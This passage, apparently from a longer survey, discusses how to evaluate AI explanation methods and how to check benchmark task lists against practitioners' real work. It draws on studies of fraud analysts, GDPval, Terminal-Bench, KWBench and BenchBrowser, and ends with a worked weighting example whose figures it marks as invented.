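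*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) describes an application-grounded test at a company that screens online payments for fraud. The company's model scores each payment, and human analysts review the uncertain cases. In the test, three professional analysts reviewed past cases of this kind, half of them fraudulent. They first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six inputs that contributed most to the score.

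| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 seconds |

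The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the data, with no help from the model. Seeing the model's score made them faster but reduced their accuracy almost to chance. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. If Jesus and colleagues had left out the data-only condition, the explanations would have looked modestly helpful, and readers wouldn't have known that the analysts did better without the score or the explanations.

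The study doesn't show that explanations are useless in general, because it had only three analysts, and they reviewed only payments the model was uncertain about, where its score was least likely to help. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the increase in speed. Asking the analysts for their opinions would not have been enough either, because they gave TreeInterpreter the most favourable answers even though they were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two methods.

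### Applications that nobody evaluated

Most application papers don't test explanations nearly this well. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed 187 papers that applied AI to a practical problem, added an explanation method and described the result as explainable. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers had not evaluated the explanations at all, even under a broad definition of evaluation that included case studies and purely computational checks as well as experiments with users.

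The researchers who evaluated their explanations were often promoting a new method. Of the 49 papers that proposed one, 16 included an evaluation, compared with 10 of the 102 papers that simply used the SHAP library. The review covered only open-access papers that cited SHAP or LIME, so these proportions may not hold for other methods. Its results are still worrying for a benchmark designer who relies on application papers.

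Such a designer would find well over 100 papers that explain decisions by listing the most important inputs, and might naturally add this to a task list and score an AI system on whether it names the right inputs. Most of the papers contain no evidence that the lists were accurate, and even an accurate list might not have helped anyone. A doctor may have wanted to know how certain the model was, or which further test to order, and the paper would look the same whether or not the list met that need. In terms of the five claims about contract review, these papers show that someone has tried the task, but not that the tested version matches what users do.

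Convenience may explain much of these methods' popularity. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. When asked why they had chosen a particular method, 52.9% mentioned that it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% mentioned its popularity, and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. Even a benchmark designer who selects application papers with great care can therefore inherit methods that were chosen for convenience.

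### Different uses need different criteria

A designer who wants to test explanations also has to decide what makes an explanation good. Liao and colleagues identified six reasons why people want explanations: to improve a model, assess what it can do, make a decision with its help, adjust its settings, learn about a subject, and audit it. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate from 1 to 5 how important 12 criteria were for each use. Another 32 people, recruited as likely users of an AI investment adviser, rated the criteria for every use except improving a model.

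Faithfulness, which means that an explanation truthfully reflects how the model works, was the most important criterion overall. The importance of other criteria depended more on the use. Completeness averaged 4.28 for auditing a model and 3.34 for making a decision, while ease of understanding averaged 3.60 for auditing and 4.07 for decisions.

Liao and colleagues suggest using such ratings as weights, which can change which method ranks first. In an invented example, method A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for ease of understanding, and method B has the opposite scores. For auditing, A's weighted total is $0.9 \times 4.28 + 0.5 \times 3.60 = 5.65$, while B's is 5.38. For decisions, A gets 5.04 and B gets 5.33. A benchmark with a single ranking would recommend the wrong method to one of these groups of users. Weighted totals can also mislead because a high score for ease of understanding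 can make up for a low one for faithfulness, even though a clear but false explanation is of little use to an auditor.

The survey also found needs that existing tests tend to miss. Both groups highly rated explanations that communicate the model's uncertainty and explanations that state their own limitations. But few explanation methods supported either, and Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure whether an explanation communicates uncertainty. The experts also seemed to underestimate how much users wanted explanations that fit their own needs and preferences. For adjusting an AI's settings, users rated this 4.09 on average, compared with 2.94 for experts. These ratings are opinions about imagined situations from fairly small groups, and the fraud analysts' answers suggest that people may not work best with the explanations they prefer.

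### When specialists disagree about the task

Specialists also disagree about what to test in some of the most familiar language-processing tasks. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 46 NLP practitioners about eight tasks, including question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis, all three of which are in HELM. They use "practitioners" for people who build or evaluate language systems, and 32 of the 46 were academic researchers. The survey therefore shows what specialists think of their own tests, but gives little evidence about the needs of, for instance, a company that wants its customer reviews analysed.

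On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated how clearly the field defines each task and how well the usual formats capture the underlying language skill. They also rated the datasets and scoring methods. No task received the top rating for clarity from every participant. Translation and coreference resolution seemed relatively well defined, while ratings for sentiment analysis and natural language inference ranged from 2 to 6.

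Participants tended to give better ratings to the formats of tasks with clearer definitions. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about what a task is will also disagree about whether a test captures it, although participants' opinions of a task may simply have influenced how they rated its test. But participants had a low opinion of how researchers score translation, even though they thought the task was well defined. Ratings below 4 were uncommon, so most participants seem to have found the usual formats acceptable, if imperfect.

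Question answering shows how a format can change what researchers think a task is. Subramonian and colleagues argue that SQuAD, an influential 2016 dataset, shifted attention from searching for information to answering questions about a supplied passage. Both are reasonable things to test, but someone who looks up a tax rule usually has to find the right passage first. A model that does well when given the passage might be much less useful to that person.

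### Should definitions come before tests with users?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research has developed in the wrong order, with researchers proposing methods before agreeing on what the methods were for or how to test them. They used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study (some may have done both). The model's classifications matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 checks, which is enough to trust the broad pattern but not small differences.

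Testing explanation methods on users may not be enough. A study may find that a method helped fraud analysts without showing why, so we can't tell whether it would help a doctor. Researchers have also developed several tests of faithfulness, but they measure different things, and a method can pass one and fail another. Unless researchers agree on what an explanation should convey, many separate user studies might never produce general knowledge.

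Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example of a better-defined goal. These identify the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision. A researcher can check whether an explanation meets that definition without recruiting anyone. But an explanation could meet the definition and still be useless, such as one telling a rejected loan applicant that they would have been approved if they were younger. Only a closer look at the applicant's situation shows that the definition also needs to exclude changes the applicant can't make.

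The conflict with use-based testing is therefore smaller than the title suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test explanations on people with specific tasks, and the last item on their checklist for new papers is evaluation with users in the intended setting. They accept automated measures as a cheaper complement if someone has shown that the measures predict how well people do a particular task. Hoyle and colleagues took a similar approach with ProxAnn, comparing their automated version with human participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues also do not insist that every project begin with a definition, since a practical need can reveal that one is missing.

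The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Critics of the foundations argument could say that practical methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because its predictions were improving, whereas explanation research has none. This is also a good reason to run more studies like the one on fraud, since the accuracy and speed of people's decisions could provide such a sign for at least some uses. Topic modelling shows the risk of relying on definitions alone. NPMI had an exact formula, but developers used it for years on neural models without checking whether a higher score meant anything to the people who read the topics.

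## How can designers check a task list against practice?

A task list can go unchecked for years, as NPMI did. Designers can compare a list with people's work in several ways, but each tests something different, so a list can pass one check and fail another.

| Check | What it can validate | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Which tasks people do, and what makes a result usable | High per person | A few enthusiasts may shape the list |
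| Ratings of frequency and importance | How much each listed task matters | Low per answer | Nobody can rate a task that isn't listed |
| Observation of work | What people do, including what they forget to mention | High, and requires access to workplaces | Rare but serious tasks may not come up |
| Tasks written by professionals | Whether inputs and outputs are realistic | High, because of pay, training and review | Writers may pick work that is easy to package |
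| Occupational databases | Whether whole areas of work are missing | Low | General descriptions leave out local tools and recent changes |
| Comparison of scores with results in use | Whether a better score means better work | Very high, and slow | Results also depend on staff training and the workplace |

Cost often decides which check a team uses. Interviews produced good tasks for OSWorld 2.0, for example, but were too expensive to scale up.

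### What people who choose AI models say about benchmarks

Two interview studies asked whether existing benchmarks help people who choose models or evaluate AI products. Most interviewees weren't practitioners in the sense used so far. For example, someone who builds a transcription tool for doctors can judge whether a test predicts the tool's quality, but doesn't do the doctors' work.

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people by video call in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All were in the United States, and only two were listed as women. Hardy and colleagues found them through professional networks, social media and recommendations from other interviewees.

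The researchers tended to treat a higher score as progress in itself, and one said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy used scores mainly to rule models out. A very poor score could end a project, but a good one didn't settle whether to release a model. One software developer had never seen a benchmark determine whether a launch went ahead. Product and policy people mainly complained that public benchmarks didn't match how people would use the model. Some wrote their own tests, and one company checked its system's output by hand.

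*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 19 people who worked on AI products. They included engineers, designers, researchers and marketing staff, at organisations ranging from fewer than five employees to more than 500. Most built products on existing models rather than training their own. Some looked at leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a full benchmark suite, such as the exam-style MMLU, to evaluate a product. Instead, 17 collected user feedback, 15 worked with subject experts and 12 began with informal "vibe checks".

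More realistic benchmarks wouldn't solve all their problems. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, because a low score doesn't show whether the fault lies in the prompt, the document search or the model.

One interviewee, who worked on voice interfaces for cars, described users thinking aloud as they tried a system. When the system did something only loosely related to the request, the technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted. A designer who had consulted only the developers would have marked that response as a failure.

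Neither study can show how common these views are, since both samples were small and people with complaints about evaluation may have been keener to take part. But the two teams recruited separately and heard much the same thing, that public scores help to compare or shortlist models but seldom settle whether a product is good enough.

### Having professionals write the tasks

OpenAI paid professionals to turn their own work into tests for GDPval. To choose the 44 occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they usually took the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay.

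They used O*NET to decide whether an occupation was mostly digital. GPT-4o labelled each of its tasks as digital or not, and the team weighted the tasks by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. If $d_i$ is 1 for a digital task and 0 for any other, and $w_i$ is the task's weight, an occupation qualified when

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i} \geq 0.6.$$

Cost narrowed this list too. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that they couldn't afford to cover more sectors or occupations, but they chose which to include by economic size rather than by which datasets existed.

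The professionals needed at least four years' experience in the occupation, and had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks. Writers based each task on work they had done, and supplied a request, any files needed and a finished product. At least three people then reviewed the task. One of them, from the same occupation, had to confirm that it was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the information supplied. None of the paper's authors graded work or produced the human answers, whereas many respondents to MedHELM's clinician survey were probably co-authors.

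The process produced 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. Experts gave the public tasks an average of 4.50 out of 5 for representativeness, which is good evidence that they resemble real work. But the experts could rate only tasks that somebody had submitted. The public set matches 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%, so most of the listed tasks have no public test.

Some work is missing from GDPval because its rules exclude tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Software also flagged submissions that looked like five minutes' work, and half of the public tasks take at least five hours. Many professionals spend much of the day on five-minute jobs, so GDPval represents substantial pieces of work better than it represents a typical day. Frequency ratings helped to select the occupations, but the main result is the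 percentage of AI products that graders judged at least as good as the professional's, so a task that comes up once a year counts as much as a weekly one.

The instructions are also more complete than many real requests. OpenAI acknowledges that a single attempt doesn't capture work that requires a model to build up context or go through several drafts.

This kind of benchmark is expensive to run as well as to build. For each model, three graders compared each of three attempts at 220 tasks with a professional's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At the project's minimum rate of $40 an hour, grading costs at least $79,000 per model if each comparison is done separately, but could cost less if graders rank several models' work together. An automated grader is much cheaper. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders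 agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Volunteers can also supply realistic tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes how contributors built Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that control a computer by typing commands. Most of its first tasks were problems that a contributor had needed to solve at work. Some tasks still took months of discussion and more than 40 hours of work by the task's author and reviewer.

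Bercovich also warns that subject experts are good at finding faults in a task but can rarely certify that it is correct. That requires someone who can foresee the different ways an agent might reach the answer, or get the reward without doing the work. Task writers can also spoil a realistic task. Many start with a request that a model can handle and delete information until the model fails, which makes the task harder but no more like the job. Terminal-Bench requires every task to be difficult, so it can't show how much of an engineer's work is routine.

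### Realistic tasks may still be rare

Professionals can recognise a situation as realistic without knowing how often it occurs. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) contains 223 tasks that test whether a model notices what kind of problem it faces. In one, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and a demand for 60 days of exclusive negotiations. A good answer identifies these terms as a sign that the buyer thinks the company is underpriced, while a weaker one only calculates what the company is worth.

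Maloo drew 185 tasks from real professional incidents and adapted the other 38 from existing benchmarks. It then made each scenario an example of a pattern from game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what other people will do. People with experience of similar situations checked whether each scenario was realistic and would challenge a senior person, and whether the documented reasoning was sound. Maloo doesn't report asking them how often they had met such a situation.

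The answer would affect how to read the scores. KWBench has 85 tasks about strategic situations, 33 about difficult judgements and 105 about ordinary professional work, such as financial analysis. For the eight best models, pass rates ranged from 0% to 39% across the strategic categories and from 50% to 75% across the ordinary ones. These rates seem to count a task as passed if any of the eight models passed it. A designer could therefore greatly raise or lower the overall score by changing the mix of tasks, even if every task were realistic.

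Maloo acknowledges that the collection leans heavily towards strategic reasoning and organisational behaviour, and reflects Western corporate norms. That may be sensible for a test of costly mistakes, since most companies rarely receive takeover offers but a bad response to one could be disastrous. Because of this skew, the best model's pass rate of 27.9% isn't an estimate of how often AI would succeed in a manager's job.

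### Matching the claim to the test

A designer can also check, without a panel, whether a benchmark supports the claims people make from its scores. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose three steps for this: name the work activity, describe the test setting, and score the product the work should produce.

They introduced work activities because the usual labels are either too broad or too narrow. A score for "healthcare" may rest on a few of the things that doctors do, while a score for "summarisation" covers only a component of somebody's work. To get labels in between, Hua and colleagues took O*NET's task statements for more skilled occupations and removed manual, performing and routine clerical work, which left 12,464. They had software rewrite most of these without professional vocabulary and group the similar ones. After four rounds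 of review with an expert panel, they had 18 activities. From most task statements to fewest, these are:

- analysis, administration, design, inspection, troubleshooting and record-keeping
- teaching, carrying out procedures, representation (acting for a client or organisation), coordination, creative production and fabrication
- appraisal, advising, investigation, emergency response, self-study and rule enforcement.

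A designer can use this list to notice a missing activity, but the number of statements doesn't measure demand. Hua and colleagues also applied the labels to ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations. The labels fit 98.3% of its 5,826 relevant entries, but the proportions changed considerably. Advising's share rose from 3.2% to 8.9% and troubleshooting's fell from 7.2% to 2.1%, largely because one database lists tasks and the other lists skills. Removing routine clerical work is also risky if a designer relies on the list alone, because data entry and paperwork were among the activities health workers most wanted to automate.

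A designer describes the setting by stating which materials and tools the system has, what role it plays and which stage of the work it takes over. The product is whatever a colleague or another system would receive. If the task is revising a report, the product would be the revised document with its sources and changes visible, so scoring only a rewritten paragraph would be weak evidence that the system can do the whole job.

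Hua and colleagues tried the framework on one task from each of the benchmarks GDPval, OfficeQA Pro and APEX-SWE. OfficeQA Pro consists of questions about a large collection of US Treasury bulletins, and APEX-SWE tests software engineering in simulated working systems.

| Benchmark | Example task | What a good score supports | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants | Producing a specified document from a full brief | Whether the tool works in a real grant review, with its approvals and records |
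| OfficeQA Pro | Calculate inflation-adjusted defence spending from old records | Finding the right figures and calculating one number | Whether the system can produce an analysis that a colleague could check |
| APEX-SWE | Write a script that uploads a file to simulated cloud storage | Completing a specified connection in a test environment | Access control, release, monitoring and reversing mistakes |

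The GDPval task is mostly inspection and design, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence about grant administration as a whole. Hua and colleagues point out that one task can't characterise a whole benchmark. They demonstrate the framework but don't test whether it helps readers draw better conclusions from scores.

Clearer reports can't replace evidence from actual use. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations set by their accuracy scores. Hua and colleagues note that such studies are local, costly and often private. The results also depend on how an organisation trains its staff and rearranges their work, so the model may not be the cause of a disappointing trial.

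### Searching existing benchmarks for gaps

Once designers know which uses matter, they can look for existing tests of those uses. *BenchBrowser* describes a search tool for this purpose. A designer types in a use, a language model writes three sample test questions for it, and the tool finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. The language model then removes results that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

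The gaps can be as specific as a single programming language. When the developers searched for tests of writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 10% for Go. A company that writes its software in Go could easily mistake a Python score for a measure of programming in general.

Ten people who work in NLP checked the tool by making 4,260 judgements about its results for 71 uses, with three people judging each result. Average relevance for different groups of uses ranged from 0.58 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant). The higher figures are probably too high, because the developers chose 30 of the uses from those that a language model had already rated best. Agreement between the ten people was only slight to moderate, mainly because they disagreed about whether results were fully or partly relevant.

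The figures for Python and Go come from the language model's ratings, not from these people. In one group of uses, the model's average was 0.88 and the human average was 0.58. A difference as large as the one between Python and Go is probably real, but smaller differences need a human check.

Finding relevant items doesn't guarantee that they measure the same thing. In a comparison of eight models, some that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on passage-completion items about the same subject. The tool also searches only tests, not evidence of what people do at work, so it can't show whether anyone needs more tests of Go or turn up a use that nobody has thought to search for.

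### A worked example

The checks are more useful in combination. Suppose that a team wants to test AI on the work that secondary-school teachers do outside lessons, and starts with a survey of published applications. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

1. The team states its sampling frame: English-language papers from 2023 to 2026, in three named databases, that report using AI for this work. It notes that this leaves out company reports and anything that schools tried without publishing. The papers yield 12 tasks. Designers have tried this step, as Liang and colleagues did when they listed the conference tracks behind HELM.
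2. It logs every task it excludes, with the reason. Five need pupils' records, three have no agreed way of scoring and two are duplicates. That leaves writing quiz questions and marking essays. Designers have partly tried this: those of ScienceAgentBench and *ResearchGym* explained some of their rejections, but a complete log is uncommon.
3. It asks 40 teachers what they did last week, and only then shows them the list. They add adapting worksheets for individual pupils and replying to parents. GDPval's professionals also started from their own work, but the value of asking before showing a list is only reasoned. It follows from the risk that a list will steer people's answers.
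4. A larger group of teachers rates how often they do each task and how much it matters. O*NET has collected such ratings for years, and GDPval used them to choose occupations.
5. The team weights each task's score by those ratings. This is only reasoned, as GDPval and MedHELM both use unweighted averages.
6. It reports what stays untested. GDPval's designers list the kinds of work they left out, and Hua and colleagues recommend doing so. Turning the omission into a range of possible scores, as below, is only reasoned.

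The team manages to build a test for worksheets, but not for replies to parents, because the letters are confidential.

| Task | Times a week | Importance (1–5) | Weight | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write quiz questions | 5 | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| Mark essays | 4 | 5 | 20% | 70% |
| Adapt worksheets | 10 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| Reply to parents | 10 | 4 | 40% | Untested |

Each weight is the frequency multiplied by the importance, as a share of the total. The survey of papers alone would have given an average score of 80%, from quizzes and essays. With worksheets included and the ratings applied, the average for the tested work is

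$$\frac{0.1 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 60}{0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3} \approx 68\%.$$

The 68% average covers only 60% of the weighted work, because it leaves out replies to parents. If the system failed at every reply, its overall score would be 41%, and if it succeeded at every one, 81%. The team should publish that range beside the 68%, because a reader who sees only the average could assume that the system is about as good at writing to parents.

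Multiplying the ratings is a rough method because it treats an importance of 4 as exactly twice an importance of 2. The team can try other weights to see how much this matters. Weighting by frequency alone gives an average of 70% for the tested work, so the choice makes little difference here. A trial would be needed to show whether a benchmark built this way predicts results in schools better than an ordinary benchmark, and nobody appears to have run a trial of the whole sequence.

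### Objections to consulting practitioners

One fair criticism of panels is that they are unrepresentative. GDPval's task writers had to show a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibilities, and most lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Their tasks may differ from those of a junior colleague. Designers can reduce this problem by inviting people at random from staff lists, including those who avoid AI, and by publishing each group's ratings separately. If new teachers and heads of department need help with different things, a separate weighted score for each group would be more useful than a combined one.

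Small panels can also miss uncommon tasks. If 5% of teachers do a task, the chance that a random panel of 40 includes none of them is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. For a panel of 19, it is 38%.

What people say they want may also differ from what they do or what helps them, as the study of fraud analysts suggested. The question in step 3 is therefore about teachers' last week, not the AI tools they would like. Memory is also unreliable, so the team could watch a few teachers at work and compare what it sees with their answers. GDPval, KWBench and Terminal-Bench all drew on work that people had done or situations they knew, but their designers don't report watching anyone do the job.

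Consulting practitioners is slow, and models may improve before a panel has finished. But most jobs change more slowly than models do, so a designer can reuse the panel's ratings for several generations of models. The ratings will still go out of date, particularly if AI changes how people organise the work. A team with little time could begin with ten short interviews. If half of all practitioners do a task, there is about a one in a thousand chance that none of ten randomly chosen people does it, though the interviews will still miss it if nobody remembers to mention it.
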